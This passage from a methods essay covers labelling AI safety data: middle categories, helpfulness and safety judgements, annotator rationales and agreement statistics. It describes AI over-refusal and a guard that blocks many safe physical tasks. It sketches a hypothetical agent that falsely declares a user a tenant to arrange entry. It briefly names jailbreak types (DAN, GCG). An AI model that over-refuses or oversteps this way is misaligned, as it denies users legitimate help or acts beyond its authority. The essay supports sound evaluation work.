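The choice of mode made a large difference when the guard checked prompts. On one public test, Aegis, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. On another, ToxicChat, loose mode scored higher, with 77.7 against 65.1. The two tests evidently use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and a guard with only two labels would have to use one of them. For responses, the two modes differed by at most 2.4 points on any of the seven English tests. The case for a middle category is therefore weaker when annotators label responses, at least on tests like these.

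The "controversial" labels in Qwen3Guard's training data came mainly from disagreements between models, not from people's judgements. Few items had the label at first, so the Qwen Team trained strict and loose models by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. It split the data in two, used models trained on one half to label the other, and marked items as controversial when the strict and loose models disagreed. This method finds cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty is a missing fact, an unclear rule or a difference in values.

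He, Cheng and colleagues divide borderline cases by what should happen next. They label a finished answer "allow" if the developer can show it unchanged, "warn" if it needs a safe revision, "review" if someone must verify something first, and "refuse" if it contains prohibited content. R2 would be "allow", and so would R1, because a refusal is harmless to show. This is another reason to record over-refusal separately. R3 would be "review" until someone settled what "entitled" means.

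Before disputes were settled, the two annotators on each item had chosen different actions for 4,032 of 27,819 items, or 14.5%. Only 82 of these disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse", while 1,468 were between "allow" and "warn". Merging "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse" would lower the disagreement rate to about 8.2%, so a two-way label can look more reliable simply because it makes fewer distinctions. The annotators also seemed able to tell the two middle actions apart. When both chose either "warn" or "review", they picked the same one 91% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it excludes every item on which either annotator chose "allow" or "refuse".

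Another option is to ask about each rule separately, as Glaese and colleagues did with Sparrow in 2022. Each label then identifies the rule that was broken, unlike a general label of "unsafe". A developer can also add a rule later without discarding the old labels. However, covering every rule takes many questions, and a conversation that a participant labelled for one of Sparrow's 23 rules could have broken any of the others without anyone recording it. Participants had also been trying to make the chatbot break the rule, so they may have been too ready to decide that it had. For the flatmate's request, asking only about L1 would identify the problem in R3 but miss the one in R1.

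### Better or safer

Preference comparisons can show differences too small to change a label of "safe" or "unsafe", but the preferred response may still break the policy. Ji and colleagues give an example in which both responses offer a plan for opposing the government. One builds up to armed revolt, while the other uses fake accounts and misleading posts to start a protest. The second is safer but still harmful under the guidelines.

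A more basic problem is that "better" combines two qualities. Most annotators would rightly choose R2 over R1, but that choice has nothing to do with safety, because both responses comply with L1. If the developer filed the choice as safety data, the data would show a safety difference that doesn't exist. An annotator who thinks safety means saying as little as possible might choose R1, and her label would count against a response that the policy allows.

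Comparing R2 with R3 is harder still. R3 contains everything in R2 plus another way in, so it is more helpful to a user who only wants to get through the door, but it may also break L1. An annotator who chooses R2 and one who chooses R3 could agree on both points and differ only in how much weight they give each. The instructions can set the weights, but InstructGPT's annotators followed opposite priorities when labelling training data and in the final evaluation, so the same pair could get opposite labels within one project.

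In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues separated helpfulness from safety. Annotators first gave each answer a safety label, with the type and severity of any harm. They then compared two answers to the same prompt and recorded which was more helpful and which was safer on separate scales. They judged helpfulness first by accuracy, then by how much relevant information the answer gave, how concise it was and how well it followed the user's instructions. According to the guidelines, a perfectly accurate and detailed answer about making a bomb does well on all of these criteria, which makes it more dangerous. Developers can use the two judgements separately in training.

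The separation also helps with refusals. In another of their examples, two responses decline to explain how to hurt someone with sulphuric acid. One contains only the refusal, while the other also gives the reason for it and describes what to do if the acid touches someone's skin. The second is more informative under the guidelines, so an annotator can reward it without marking the first as unsafe. With R1 and R2, she would record that R2 is better and that neither is safer.

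But Ji and colleagues' guidelines make that last answer difficult. Annotators must decide which response is safer even when both have the same level of harm, unless the content is very similar. R1 and R2 are not similar, so an annotator may feel obliged to choose one, and she could easily pick the refusal. A developer who doesn't want to reward empty refusals should allow ties whenever both responses comply with the policy.

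Asking two questions doesn't guarantee independent answers. The same person compared both qualities on one screen, so her opinion of one could influence her opinion of the other. The screen also showed GPT-4's suggested safety label and its reasons. In the study by He, Cheng and colleagues, annotators worked without a language model's help and without seeing each other's decisions. This takes longer but is better for finding out what people think.

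### Long conversations, images and actions

An annotator labelling a long conversation must know how much of it her label covers. Under Qwen3Guard's instructions, the labeller sees the conversation but judges only the last response. Sparrow's participants judged whether the model had followed the rule over a whole conversation. A label on the last response shows the developer exactly which text to correct, but it can miss a violation that builds up gradually. A user could ask which locks are weak, then which tools open them, and many turns later how to use the tools. Each response might omit steps that the others supply, so none is usable alone. The policy should require annotators to count instructions from earlier turns, so that they can label the response that completes the instructions and cite the earlier responses as evidence.

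A user's account can also change during a conversation. He may claim at the start to be a tenant and later mention that he moved out in March. L1 depends on his account, so the annotator should note the turn in which each fact appears. A response the model gave before he mentioned moving out may still be safe, because the policy required the model to accept his account.

Images add facts the user may not mention. In one example from *Guarding with Judgment*, a user asks how to find the lift and includes a picture showing flames and smoke. The request is harmless by itself, but directing someone to a lift during a fire could kill them. Another example uses a photograph of a frayed lifting sling. The response needs a warning if the user wants to hoist a crate, but not if he wants to use the sling in a lesson without lifting anything. An annotator who labelled the image and the text separately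 and then combined the labels would miss the difference.

He, Cheng and colleagues' annotators therefore recorded the risk in the image separately from the risk created by the image and request together. They also recorded the user's intent, the rule that applied to the request, the rule's disposition (what it requires the model to do), and the final action. As evidence, they marked either an exact stretch of text or a box on the image. The form for finished answers was shorter, covering whether the answer itself did something harmful, whether to publish it, how the model had behaved and the supporting evidence. A project applying L1 should ask annotators to record the rule for answers too. Otherwise, the record for R3 wouldn't show which clause caused the difficulty.

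Suppose the locked-out user attaches a photograph of the door with a notice taped to it. If the notice is a court order barring him from the flat, the annotator draws a box around it and no longer has to accept his account. If the notice is too blurred to read, she marks the evidence as uncertain. She shouldn't assume it is an eviction notice or ignore it because she can't read it.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, create a different problem for L1. An agent might respond to the flatmate's request by booking a locksmith and ticking a box to declare that the user is the tenant, then send only the final message "The locksmith will arrive at four". L1 doesn't apply to that message because it contains no instructions, even though the agent may have arranged an unlawful entry. The developer needs a clause about arranging entry and another about making declarations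 on the user's behalf. The annotator needs a log of the agent's actions and their results, because the final message may leave out the important step. She should mark the first action that broke a clause, note what information the agent had at that point, and record whether it could still undo the action.

Over-refusal deserves as much attention here as in conversation. He, Cheng and colleagues tested guards on MSSBench, which puts the same request in safe and unsafe settings and includes physical tasks in homes and workshops. Without a guard, the model they tested handled 97.6% of the safe physical tasks correctly but only 5.5% of the unsafe ones, because it went along with nearly everything. When their own guard, JudiAct, checked the finished answers, the model's score rose to 84.0% on unsafe tasks but fell to 36.6% on safe ones. The test used proposed actions rather than an agent's real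 ones, but a project that recorded only violations would have captured the improvement on unsafe tasks and missed the decline on safe ones. The "review" label is particularly useful for agents, because asking the user whether he is still a tenant takes a moment, but the agent can't undo the entry once the locksmith has opened the door.

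## Writing the rationale, and what requiring one does to the labels

Two annotators who read "entitled" differently give R3 opposite labels, but a reviewer can't tell from the labels alone that they disagree about one word. The reviewer might suspect instead that one missed the paragraph on bypassing the lock, or that the other marks down any answer about locks. Asking each annotator for a rationale is the obvious way to find out, but it adds work to every item. A developer therefore needs to know what to ask for and whether asking improves the labels.

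### What a sufficient rationale contains

To write a sufficient rationale under the invented policy, an annotator identifies the clause, quotes the evidence and explains how it meets the clause's conditions. The annotator also names any exception they considered and states what would change the label. This last part is easy to leave out, but it helps most when the policy is unclear, because it shows which judgement the label depends on.

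Suppose the annotator who labelled R3 unsafe wrote this:

> Used my best judgement.

The reviewer can do nothing with it except label R3 again from the beginning. He can't even tell whether the annotator read the response. She might instead have restated her label at greater length:

> Unsafe, because it gives dangerous information about breaking in.

This does make a misplaced click unlikely. But "dangerous information" could mean the bypass paragraph or the whole subject of locks, and the annotator doesn't mention permission, on which L1 depends. She may have been applying a rule of her own, such as "do not help with crime". The reviewer still has to do most of the work again. A sufficient rationale would look more like this:

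> I applied the first sentence of L1. The paragraph from "If nobody can let you in" to "the door should open" names a tool and gives every step, so a beginner could follow it. The user says "My flatmate changed the lock" but doesn't mention a tenancy or anyone's permission. I read "entitled" as having a legal right to enter. The exception for lawful ways in covers the landlord, the police and the locksmith, but not this paragraph. I would label R3 safe if he had said he was a tenant, or if living in the flat is enough to make him "entitled".

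Now the reviewer can check that the paragraph is in R3 and that a beginner could follow it. He can also compare this rationale with that of the other annotator, who cited the same clause and paragraph but took "entitled" to mean living in the flat. Neither annotator needs retraining, because the policy doesn't define the word. The reviewer can ask the policy's author to define it, then search for other rationales that depended on it and correct their labels.

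Few items need this much writing. For R2, the annotator could write that all the routes are lawful, that nothing explains how to open the lock, and that adding a paragraph naming a tool and giving steps would change the label. For R1, she should cite L1's second sentence and note that the response offers none of the help that sentence allows, because otherwise the reviewer can't see why she recorded an over-refusal.

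### Copied text, clause numbers and free text

The quickest rationale to give is a clause number picked from a list. It lets the developer count violations by clause and see which clauses produce the most disagreement. But both annotators would pick L1 for R3, so the developer couldn't tell from the number why their labels differ.

Annotators can also copy or highlight part of the text. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people classify film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. A program can check that a copied passage occurs in the text and measure how much two annotators' passages overlap.

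The passage can be too short or too long to be useful. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked people to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and tried several kinds of rationale in pilot studies. Single keywords revealed little about a worker's thinking and might have encouraged workers to accept any page that contained a search term. A very long passage would have saved a reviewer little time. Without instructions on length, workers copied too little, so the researchers settled on two or three sentences. Keywords would be a poor choice for L1 too, because an annotator who highlights only "lock pick" may be reacting to the phrase rather than to usable instructions.

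Even a well-chosen passage doesn't show how the annotator interpreted it. In the film review study, two of the researchers sometimes highlighted the same words to support opposite labels, as with a passage that began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The annotators who disagree about R3 could do the same with the bypass paragraph.

Copied text is also better at showing that a response breaks L1 than that it complies, because one paragraph can be enough to show a violation, while compliance depends on the whole response. Kutlu and colleagues found a similar problem with irrelevant pages. Workers usually copied something that summed up the page, such as an advertisement for Adobe's Flash Player on a page that was supposed to be about a Minnesota radio programme. Others wrote "N/A", which is understandable, since they would have had to copy the entire page to show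 that it was irrelevant.

One solution is to require a passage only for "unsafe" labels. Kutlu and colleagues rejected the equivalent for their task because workers might have chosen whichever label took less effort. In safety work, the rule would give a tired annotator a reason to choose "safe". They also describe a later project on Arabic web search, which offered a list of standard reasons for irrelevant pages and a text box for other cases. A list for L1 could include "no instructions for getting in" and "instructions given, but the user has permission".

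Free text is the most flexible form because the annotator can discuss the policy and mention facts that are missing from the conversation. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from the company that pays Project Lily's contractors, asks annotators to explain each ranking in writing and name the trade-offs they made, such as preferring a more accurate response that is also somewhat harmful. The template shows what a vendor considers normal practice, but not whether the explanations are any good. Kutlu and colleagues report that when an earlier researcher made written feedback compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. But one of their own workers asked for a comment box instead of having to copy and paste.

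On a reasonable form for L1, annotators would give the clause number and a passage or standard reason for every item. They would add a sentence or two of free text when they relied on an exception or were unsure. The record for R3 would then contain "L1", the bypass paragraph and a note about "entitled". Annotating R2 this way would take only a few seconds longer than giving it a bare label.

### Why developers might want them

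Requiring rationales may make annotators more careful. An annotator can click "unsafe" without reading the output, but finding a passage that supports the label takes some attention. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that inventing a plausible rationale for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. Annotators may also expect a reviewer to catch careless answers more easily when they have to give a rationale.

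Rationales also give annotators a way to challenge a decision. The labelling company CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, checked workers with test questions and encouraged customers to attach a reason to each correct answer. Workers who disagreed could appeal. This is fairer than just marking them wrong, and it may expose a mistake in the gold label, the expert label used as the reference.

In a pilot study by Kutlu and colleagues, workers agreed with each other and with a researcher who had judged the pages independently, but not with the official expert judgements. The researcher studied the official judgements closely but never found out why. The experts had left no reasons, so the team switched to another dataset. A later project, reported in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), used workers' rationales to examine such disagreements. Many of the workers' answers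 were plausible, and in many cases the original expert had made a mistake. Without the rationales, it would have been easy to count all of these disagreements as workers' errors.

Rationales can also show where a policy is incomplete, as the note on "entitled" does, and developers can use them as training data. Zaidan and colleagues collected theirs mainly to teach a classifier which phrases mattered.

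### Testing whether labels improve

Kutlu and colleagues tested whether asking workers for a supporting passage improves their labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a description of what someone was searching for, looked at a web page and rated its relevance on a four-point scale. In one version, they gave only the rating. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it, or typed a set phrase if the text didn't help. In a third, other workers then saw the first worker's rating and passage and could confirm or change the rating.

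The researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages in each version, or 10,500 in all. They didn't screen the workers or include test questions. They compared the workers' judgements with expert ones from TREC, a programme at the American standards institute NIST for testing search systems. The table gives the results after the researchers reduced the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant".

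| | Rating only | Rating and passage | Rating and passage, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 65% | 80% | 85% with one reviewer |
| Accuracy of five people by majority vote | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The middle column is the most interesting because the researchers calculated it without using the copied passages. Asking for a passage was still associated with a gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy for a single judge. With three workers per page, accuracy was close to 90%, higher than five workers achieved when they weren't asked for passages. The gain also remained when the researchers kept TREC's three grades of relevance, with single-judge accuracy rising from 47% to 64%.

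Experienced workers, defined as those who completed at least 20 tasks, averaged 29 seconds when they had to supply a passage and 27 when they didn't. Kutlu and colleagues think the difference is small because people already look for supporting text when they judge a page, so copying it adds little time. Only about 8% of workers were experienced, although they produced roughly half of the judgements. Everyone started slowly, and workers who had to supply a passage sped up more gradually.

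The experiment's main weakness is that both versions paid five cents. As the researchers acknowledge, workers who expected the passage to take longer could avoid the task, give up on it or rush, so some of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving. The researchers checked whether experience explained the difference, using the 43% of the data that remained after an accidental loss. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, and experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both versions. Experience is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but careful newcomers may still have been more willing to stay than careless ones. In an open marketplace, it hardly matters whether accuracy rose because careless workers left or because those who stayed did better work. A laboratory that assigns work to a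 fixed team should expect a smaller benefit if much of the gain came from people leaving.

The review results also need careful interpretation. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first judges' errors and introduced no new ones. That would bring accuracy to 96%, which is the table's figure for four reviewers. With one reviewer, accuracy was only 85%, probably in part because the researchers counted a page as irrelevant whenever the judge and reviewer disagreed. The kappa of 0.85 isn't directly comparable with the other two, because all the reviewers of a page saw the same rating and passage and so didn't reach their answers independently.

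Two cases show how review helped. One worker rated a page about adopting dogs "Definitely Not Relevant" but copied a passage inviting readers to adopt one, and the reviewer corrected the mistake. Another reviewer, suspecting that the searcher was in the United States, lowered the rating of an Australian dog rescue site. The search description didn't mention a country, though location matters to someone who wants a dog. A reviewer of safety labels could find a gap in a policy in the same way.

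### Costs and contrary results

Rationales took much longer in the film review study. Zaidan and colleagues timed two paid students and two members of their own team as they classified some reviews, and as they both classified and highlighted phrases in others. For the same amount of text, three of them took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long when they also highlighted, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. But they marked an average of five to eleven phrases per review, while Kutlu and colleagues asked for one short passage. The time depends heavily on how much evidence the developer requests.

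The film-review labels also had little room to improve, because annotators were between 92% and 97% accurate across the two tasks whether or not they highlighted anything. Kutlu and colleagues started from 65% accuracy, with unscreened workers paid a few cents per page. A trained safety team's accuracy on clear cases will probably start closer to that of the film-review annotators, so a gain of 15 points on those cases would be surprising.

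Free-text rationales have had less encouraging results than copied passages. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers justified their answers, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on additional labels improved it more. They also cite a 2017 study of image labelling by Chang and colleagues, in which asking for justifications alone had no effect on accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that copied passages work better because they are easier to check and make workers feel more accountable. That could be right, but the studies also used different tasks, which may account for the different results.

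The evidence on using rationales to discard bad labels is also mixed. Kutlu and colleagues assumed that accurate workers would choose similar passages, so they kept only judgements whose passages overlapped well with another worker's. With five workers per page, this raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. But the same approach reduced accuracy in their 2018 study, and they don't know why. The method is also risky in safety work. If four annotators quote the lawful advice at the start of R3 and one quotes the bypass paragraph near the end, the filter would discard the judgement of the only annotator who noticed that paragraph.

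None of this evidence about accuracy comes from applying a safety policy, and the strongest result is about search relevance. A worker can often settle whether a page offers dogs for adoption by finding the right sentence. Looking for a sentence would also help an annotator notice R3's bypass paragraph, so the result probably applies to mistakes caused by careless reading. It's much less likely to apply to disagreements about "entitled", because no sentence in the response defines the word.

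A developer could test this on its own policy fairly easily. It would randomly assign annotators to give labels with or without rationales, pay them by the hour so that nobody loses money by being thorough, and use responses that experts had already labelled. It should compare how often each group wrongly answers "safe" and how often it wrongly answers "unsafe". Quoting a violation is easier than proving there isn't one, so requiring annotators to quote a passage might make them too ready to answer "unsafe", and this might not be visible in an overall accuracy figure.

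### What annotators write when asked

Even if rationales didn't improve any labels, they could reveal what annotators were judging. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues collected 5,372 comments on 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful images. The researchers recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each person rated about 50 images. For each image, participants rated how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it, chose from a list of reasons, and could add a comment.

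Many comments were about the prompt, although the instructions told participants to concentrate on the image. One participant wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." That participant evidently judged the two separately, but others commented only on the prompt, and their ratings alone wouldn't show whether they had judged the image separately. Oesterling and colleagues warn of the same confusion between prompt and response in datasets that give the pair a single label.

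Some participants also treated poor image quality as a sign of harm. One dismissed a distorted face as harmless, but another thought the distortion in a different picture was "indicative of pain". Someone else found red paint frightening because most people would take it for blood. A developer who saw only the ratings might look for violence in these images and find none. The comments support Wang and colleagues' recommendation to add a separate question about image quality.

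Participants generally rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, but nobody had told them who the "others" were. They might have been thinking of children, people shown in the picture or the public at large. A rationale that names who is at risk would make such a rating much easier to interpret.

Because the comments were optional, they can't show how common any of these problems were. Participants commented on 16.8% of the items they rated. A third of participants never commented, while about 14% did so more than 20 times, so a fairly small group wrote a large share of the comments. The researchers also couldn't ask follow-up questions. Comments like these are most useful in a pilot, where a single remark may expose a confusing instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest using open-ended answers selectively, or to test a task's design before the main project.

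In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked for much more personal explanations. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for beauty products. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with aspects of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained how these had affected their judgement. The researchers call this "reflexive annotating". They also interviewed five of the workers.

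Some explanations were hard to interpret. One worker highlighted "exclusive" in the beauty advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", so it isn't clear whether she approved of it. Another said in an interview that she hadn't written that something was good because she thought it was obvious. Annotators applying L1 may do this too, so the form should ask how the quoted passage affects the label instead of leaving an empty box. Fixed categories could also obscure what a worker meant. One worker criticised the advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged her comment "gender". She also mentioned gendered beauty standards, so the tag was partly right, but anyone who counted only the tags would have missed her main point.

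The same worker had described the job advertisement as "very fair", but then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude other fluent speakers. Writing the explanation may have made her reread the text, as rationales are meant to do. But the study had no comparison group, and a revised judgement isn't necessarily a better one. The study also concerned fairness, and workers had no safety policy to apply.

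Writing this kind of explanation also takes a lot of time and can be upsetting. Annotators spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, including preliminary questions about identity. Some recalled painful experiences or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote very little, which the researchers interpret as a decision to hold back. The extra information may justify this if a developer wants to know how people's lives affect their views of harm. But a developer that wants annotators to apply L1 should ask about the clause and the evidence, so that an annotator doesn't have to disclose that she was once evicted to explain a label about a lock.

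### Whether people know their own reasons

A more fundamental objection is that people often can't accurately report why they made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper is the classic psychological work on this. Oesterling and colleagues point to such research when they argue that an annotator's explanation may be a rationalisation she constructs after deciding. They also object that explanations add substantially to the cost of annotation and that free text is hard to compare across annotators.

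Suppose the annotator had read six conversations with obvious burglars just before she saw R3. They made her suspicious, and she decided almost at once that it was unsafe. She then looked at L1, found the bypass paragraph and wrote the full rationale about the missing tenancy. She may sincerely believe that the rationale describes how she reached her decision. If she had read six conversations with locked-out tenants instead, she might have written an equally convincing rationale for "safe".

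The objection is sound if the developer treats a rationale as a report of what caused the label. But a rationale can also be a justification, and then its value doesn't depend on how the annotator made up her mind. A reviewer can still check the conversation to see whether R3's instructions are usable and whether the user mentioned a tenancy.

Rationales therefore remain useful in several ways despite the objection. A reviewer can use them to check a label or hear an appeal. The policy's author can learn from them that "entitled" has two defensible readings, whether or not either reading produced the label. The accuracy gain that Kutlu and colleagues found doesn't depend on honest introspection, because they measured it by comparing the labels with experts' judgements. Developers can also train a model on the passages that support a label, as long as they don't assume the passages record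 how a person thinks.

A fluent annotator may defend a bad label so well that the reviewer accepts it, especially if the reviewer reads the rationale before forming a view. Reviewers should therefore label at least a sample of items before reading the rationales. To limit the time spent writing rationales, a developer can ask for only a clause number and passage on most items and keep full explanations for severe, borderline or disputed ones.

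The objection does rule out using rationales alone to diagnose an annotator's habits. Someone who is stricter with users who write poor English is unlikely to say so, and may not know it. The statement of what would change the label is a partial exception, because the developer can test it. If the annotator says she would accept R3 if the user were a tenant, the developer can show her the same conversation some weeks later with a tenancy added. If she still labels R3 unsafe, something other than the tenancy is affecting her judgement. To find out whether seeing several burglars in a row makes her stricter, the developer would have to compare her labels on similar responses that she read after different conversations. Oesterling and colleagues also infer each annotator's working rules from labels instead of explanations.

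## Measuring how far annotators agree

A rationale can explain a single disagreement, but a developer also needs to know how often annotators disagree when they label the same responses independently. Suppose annotators A and B each apply L1 to the same 200 responses to questions about locks, with these invented results:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 12 | 8 | 20 |
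| A: safe | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

A and B gave the same label to 12 + 174 = 186 responses, so their observed agreement is 186/200, or 0.93. Observed agreement is easy to explain, but it can make annotators look better than they are when nearly every response is safe. If A had clicked "safe" 200 times without reading anything, she would still have agreed with B on 182 responses, an observed agreement of 0.91.

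### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have devised several measures that allow for the agreement people would reach by chance. Most of them have the same form:

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The measures have the form (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ mainly in how they calculate Pₑ.

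The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators who label the same items. He calculated chance agreement from how often each of them uses each label:

Pₑ = Σ aₖbₖ

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of items that A and B label k. A labels 10% of the responses unsafe and B labels 9% unsafe, so Pₑ is (0.10 × 0.09) + (0.90 × 0.91) = 0.828. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or 0.59.

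A different 200 responses would give a somewhat different kappa. A simple approximation for its standard error is

√[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/N] / (1 − Pₑ),

where N is the number of items. This comes to about 0.105, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.80. That's a very wide range for a project that has already paid for 400 labels.

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups in 1971. His kappa requires the same number of labels on every item, but different people can supply them. If n annotators label item i and nᵢₖ of them choose label k, the agreement on that item is

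Pᵢ = Σ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

which is the share of pairs of annotators who match. With three annotators, Pᵢ is 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items, and Pₑ is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is label k's share of all the labels. For A and B, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.59.

Real projects often have gaps, because people leave or skip items, and one response ends up with four labels and another with two. Krippendorff's alpha, developed by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, can use all of these except items with a single label. It starts from disagreement:

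α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data, whichever items they came from. A and B disagreed on 14 of 200 responses, so Dₒ is 0.07. Together they gave 38 unsafe labels and 362 safe ones, so Dₑ is (2 × 38 × 362) / (400 × 399), or 0.172, and alpha is 0.59.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two labels are. Suppose annotators grade responses as safe, minor, moderate or severe, scored from 0 to 3. If the developer squares the difference between two scores, a disagreement between moderate and severe counts as 1 and one between safe and severe counts as 9. Squaring treats the grades as evenly spaced, which is doubtful for severity, so Krippendorff also defined a distance that uses only their order.

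Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed AC1 in 2008. With q possible labels, his formula for chance agreement is

Pₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1).

In the example, 9.5% of the labels are "unsafe", so Pₑ is 2 × 0.095 × 0.905 = 0.172 and AC1 is 0.92. With only two labels, Gwet's Pₑ and Fleiss' Pₑ always add up to 1. When one label is rare, the expected chance agreement is therefore high under Fleiss' formula and low under Gwet's.

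| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses only items that both labelled | Has a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Not in the standard formula | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Has an extended version | Has a related measure, AC2 |

For most safety projects, alpha is the most practical of the four, because the same formula works for yes-or-no labels, severity grades and datasets with missing labels. Alpha and the two kappas usually give similar results, but AC1 can give a very different one.

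### Why rare harms lower kappa

Suppose A and B now label another 200 responses, about half of them unsafe. They both label 93 "unsafe" and 93 "safe", and each labels 7 "unsafe" that the other labels "safe". They disagree on 14 responses, as before, so observed agreement is still 0.93, but kappa is 0.86 instead of 0.59.

Kappa differs between the two sets because it compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. In the balanced set, chance would produce disagreement on 50% of responses, so the actual 7% is a small part of that. In the original set, chance would produce disagreement on only 17.2%, and 7% is about two fifths of that. Only 26 responses in the original set received an "unsafe" label from anyone, and A and B disagreed about 14 of them.

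In *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the paradox that two people can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa when nearly all the items belong in one category. They also objected that Cohen's kappa can rise when annotators differ more in how often they use each label. If A alone had chosen "unsafe" in all 14 disagreements in the original table, her rate of unsafe labels would be more than double B's, yet kappa would rise from 0.593 to 0.599.

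Their remedy was to report agreement on each label separately. For unsafe responses, agreement is twice the number of responses that both annotators labelled unsafe, divided by the total number of unsafe labels they gave, or (2 × 12) / (20 + 18) = 0.63. For safe responses it's 0.96. These two figures are easy to understand, and they show that the annotators agreed less on the unsafe label.

Gwet objected that Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement as if both annotators picked labels at random, at their usual rates. A careful annotator who reads a soup recipe and labels it safe isn't guessing, and neither is the colleague who agrees with her. Gwet argued that only the difficult items involve anything like guessing, so a formula that puts chance agreement at 83% is badly wrong.

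Krippendorff took the opposite view, arguing that annotators can show that they distinguish two kinds of item only if the data contain enough of both. When almost everything is safe, there is little evidence that they can recognise an unsafe response, so a low score is justified. He therefore saw no paradox, because 174 matching "safe" labels are not good evidence of that ability.

The annotator who clicks "safe" 200 times without reading the responses is a useful test of the two positions. Compared with B's labels in the original table, her kappa is 0 and her AC1 is 0.90, so a developer who relied on AC1 would conclude that she was doing well. In safety work, Krippendorff has the better argument, because the annotator's job is to find the rare unsafe response.

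Gwet and those who agree with him are still right that a low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators were careless or the policy was bad. It also makes no sense to require the same kappa for a common harm and a very rare one. The simplest precaution is to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer, or at least to publish observed agreement, a chance-corrected figure and agreement on the unsafe label.

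### The same effect in real labels

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. To test it, the researchers had three people label responses to nine kinds of prompt, using a safety policy from the industry consortium MLCommons. The table shows three of the nine sets, each with 100 responses. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that all three annotators labelled every response.

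| Type of prompt | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | Rarer label's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN: tells the model to play a character without restrictions | 92% | 0.527 | About 6% |
| GCG: adds a string of characters found by automated search | 80% | 0.725 | About 41% |
| Puzzler: hints at a harmful request without stating it | 64% | 0.475 | About 35% |

The annotators were unanimous more often on the DAN responses than on the GCG ones, but their kappa was much lower for DAN because one label was rare in that set. The kappas for DAN and Puzzler were similar, although the annotators split over 8 responses in the DAN set and 36 in the Puzzler set. Someone should read the 36 to find out what went wrong. For DAN, the developer mostly needs more examples of the rare label before it can tell whether anything is wrong.

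Two other sets, one of responses to ordinary instructions and one of responses to attacks tailored to a particular model, have a reported kappa of 1.000. The annotators were unanimous on both. The accuracy scores that Suleymanov and colleagues give for classifiers imply that every response in the ordinary set was labelled safe and every response in the tailored set unsafe. When all the labels are identical, Pₑ is 1 and kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Treating it as 1.000 raises the average. The researchers report a mean kappa of 0.786 over the nine sets, but the mean of the other seven is 0.72.

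### What counts as good agreement

*CourtGuard* describes the DAN kappa as "moderate" and the GCG kappa as "substantial". These labels come from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: up to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. They wanted labels for discussing an example, but researchers have used them to grade kappa values ever since.

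Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. No calculation shows that labels become usable at 0.667. Krippendorff said that the right threshold depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, which people tend to forget when they quote the numbers.

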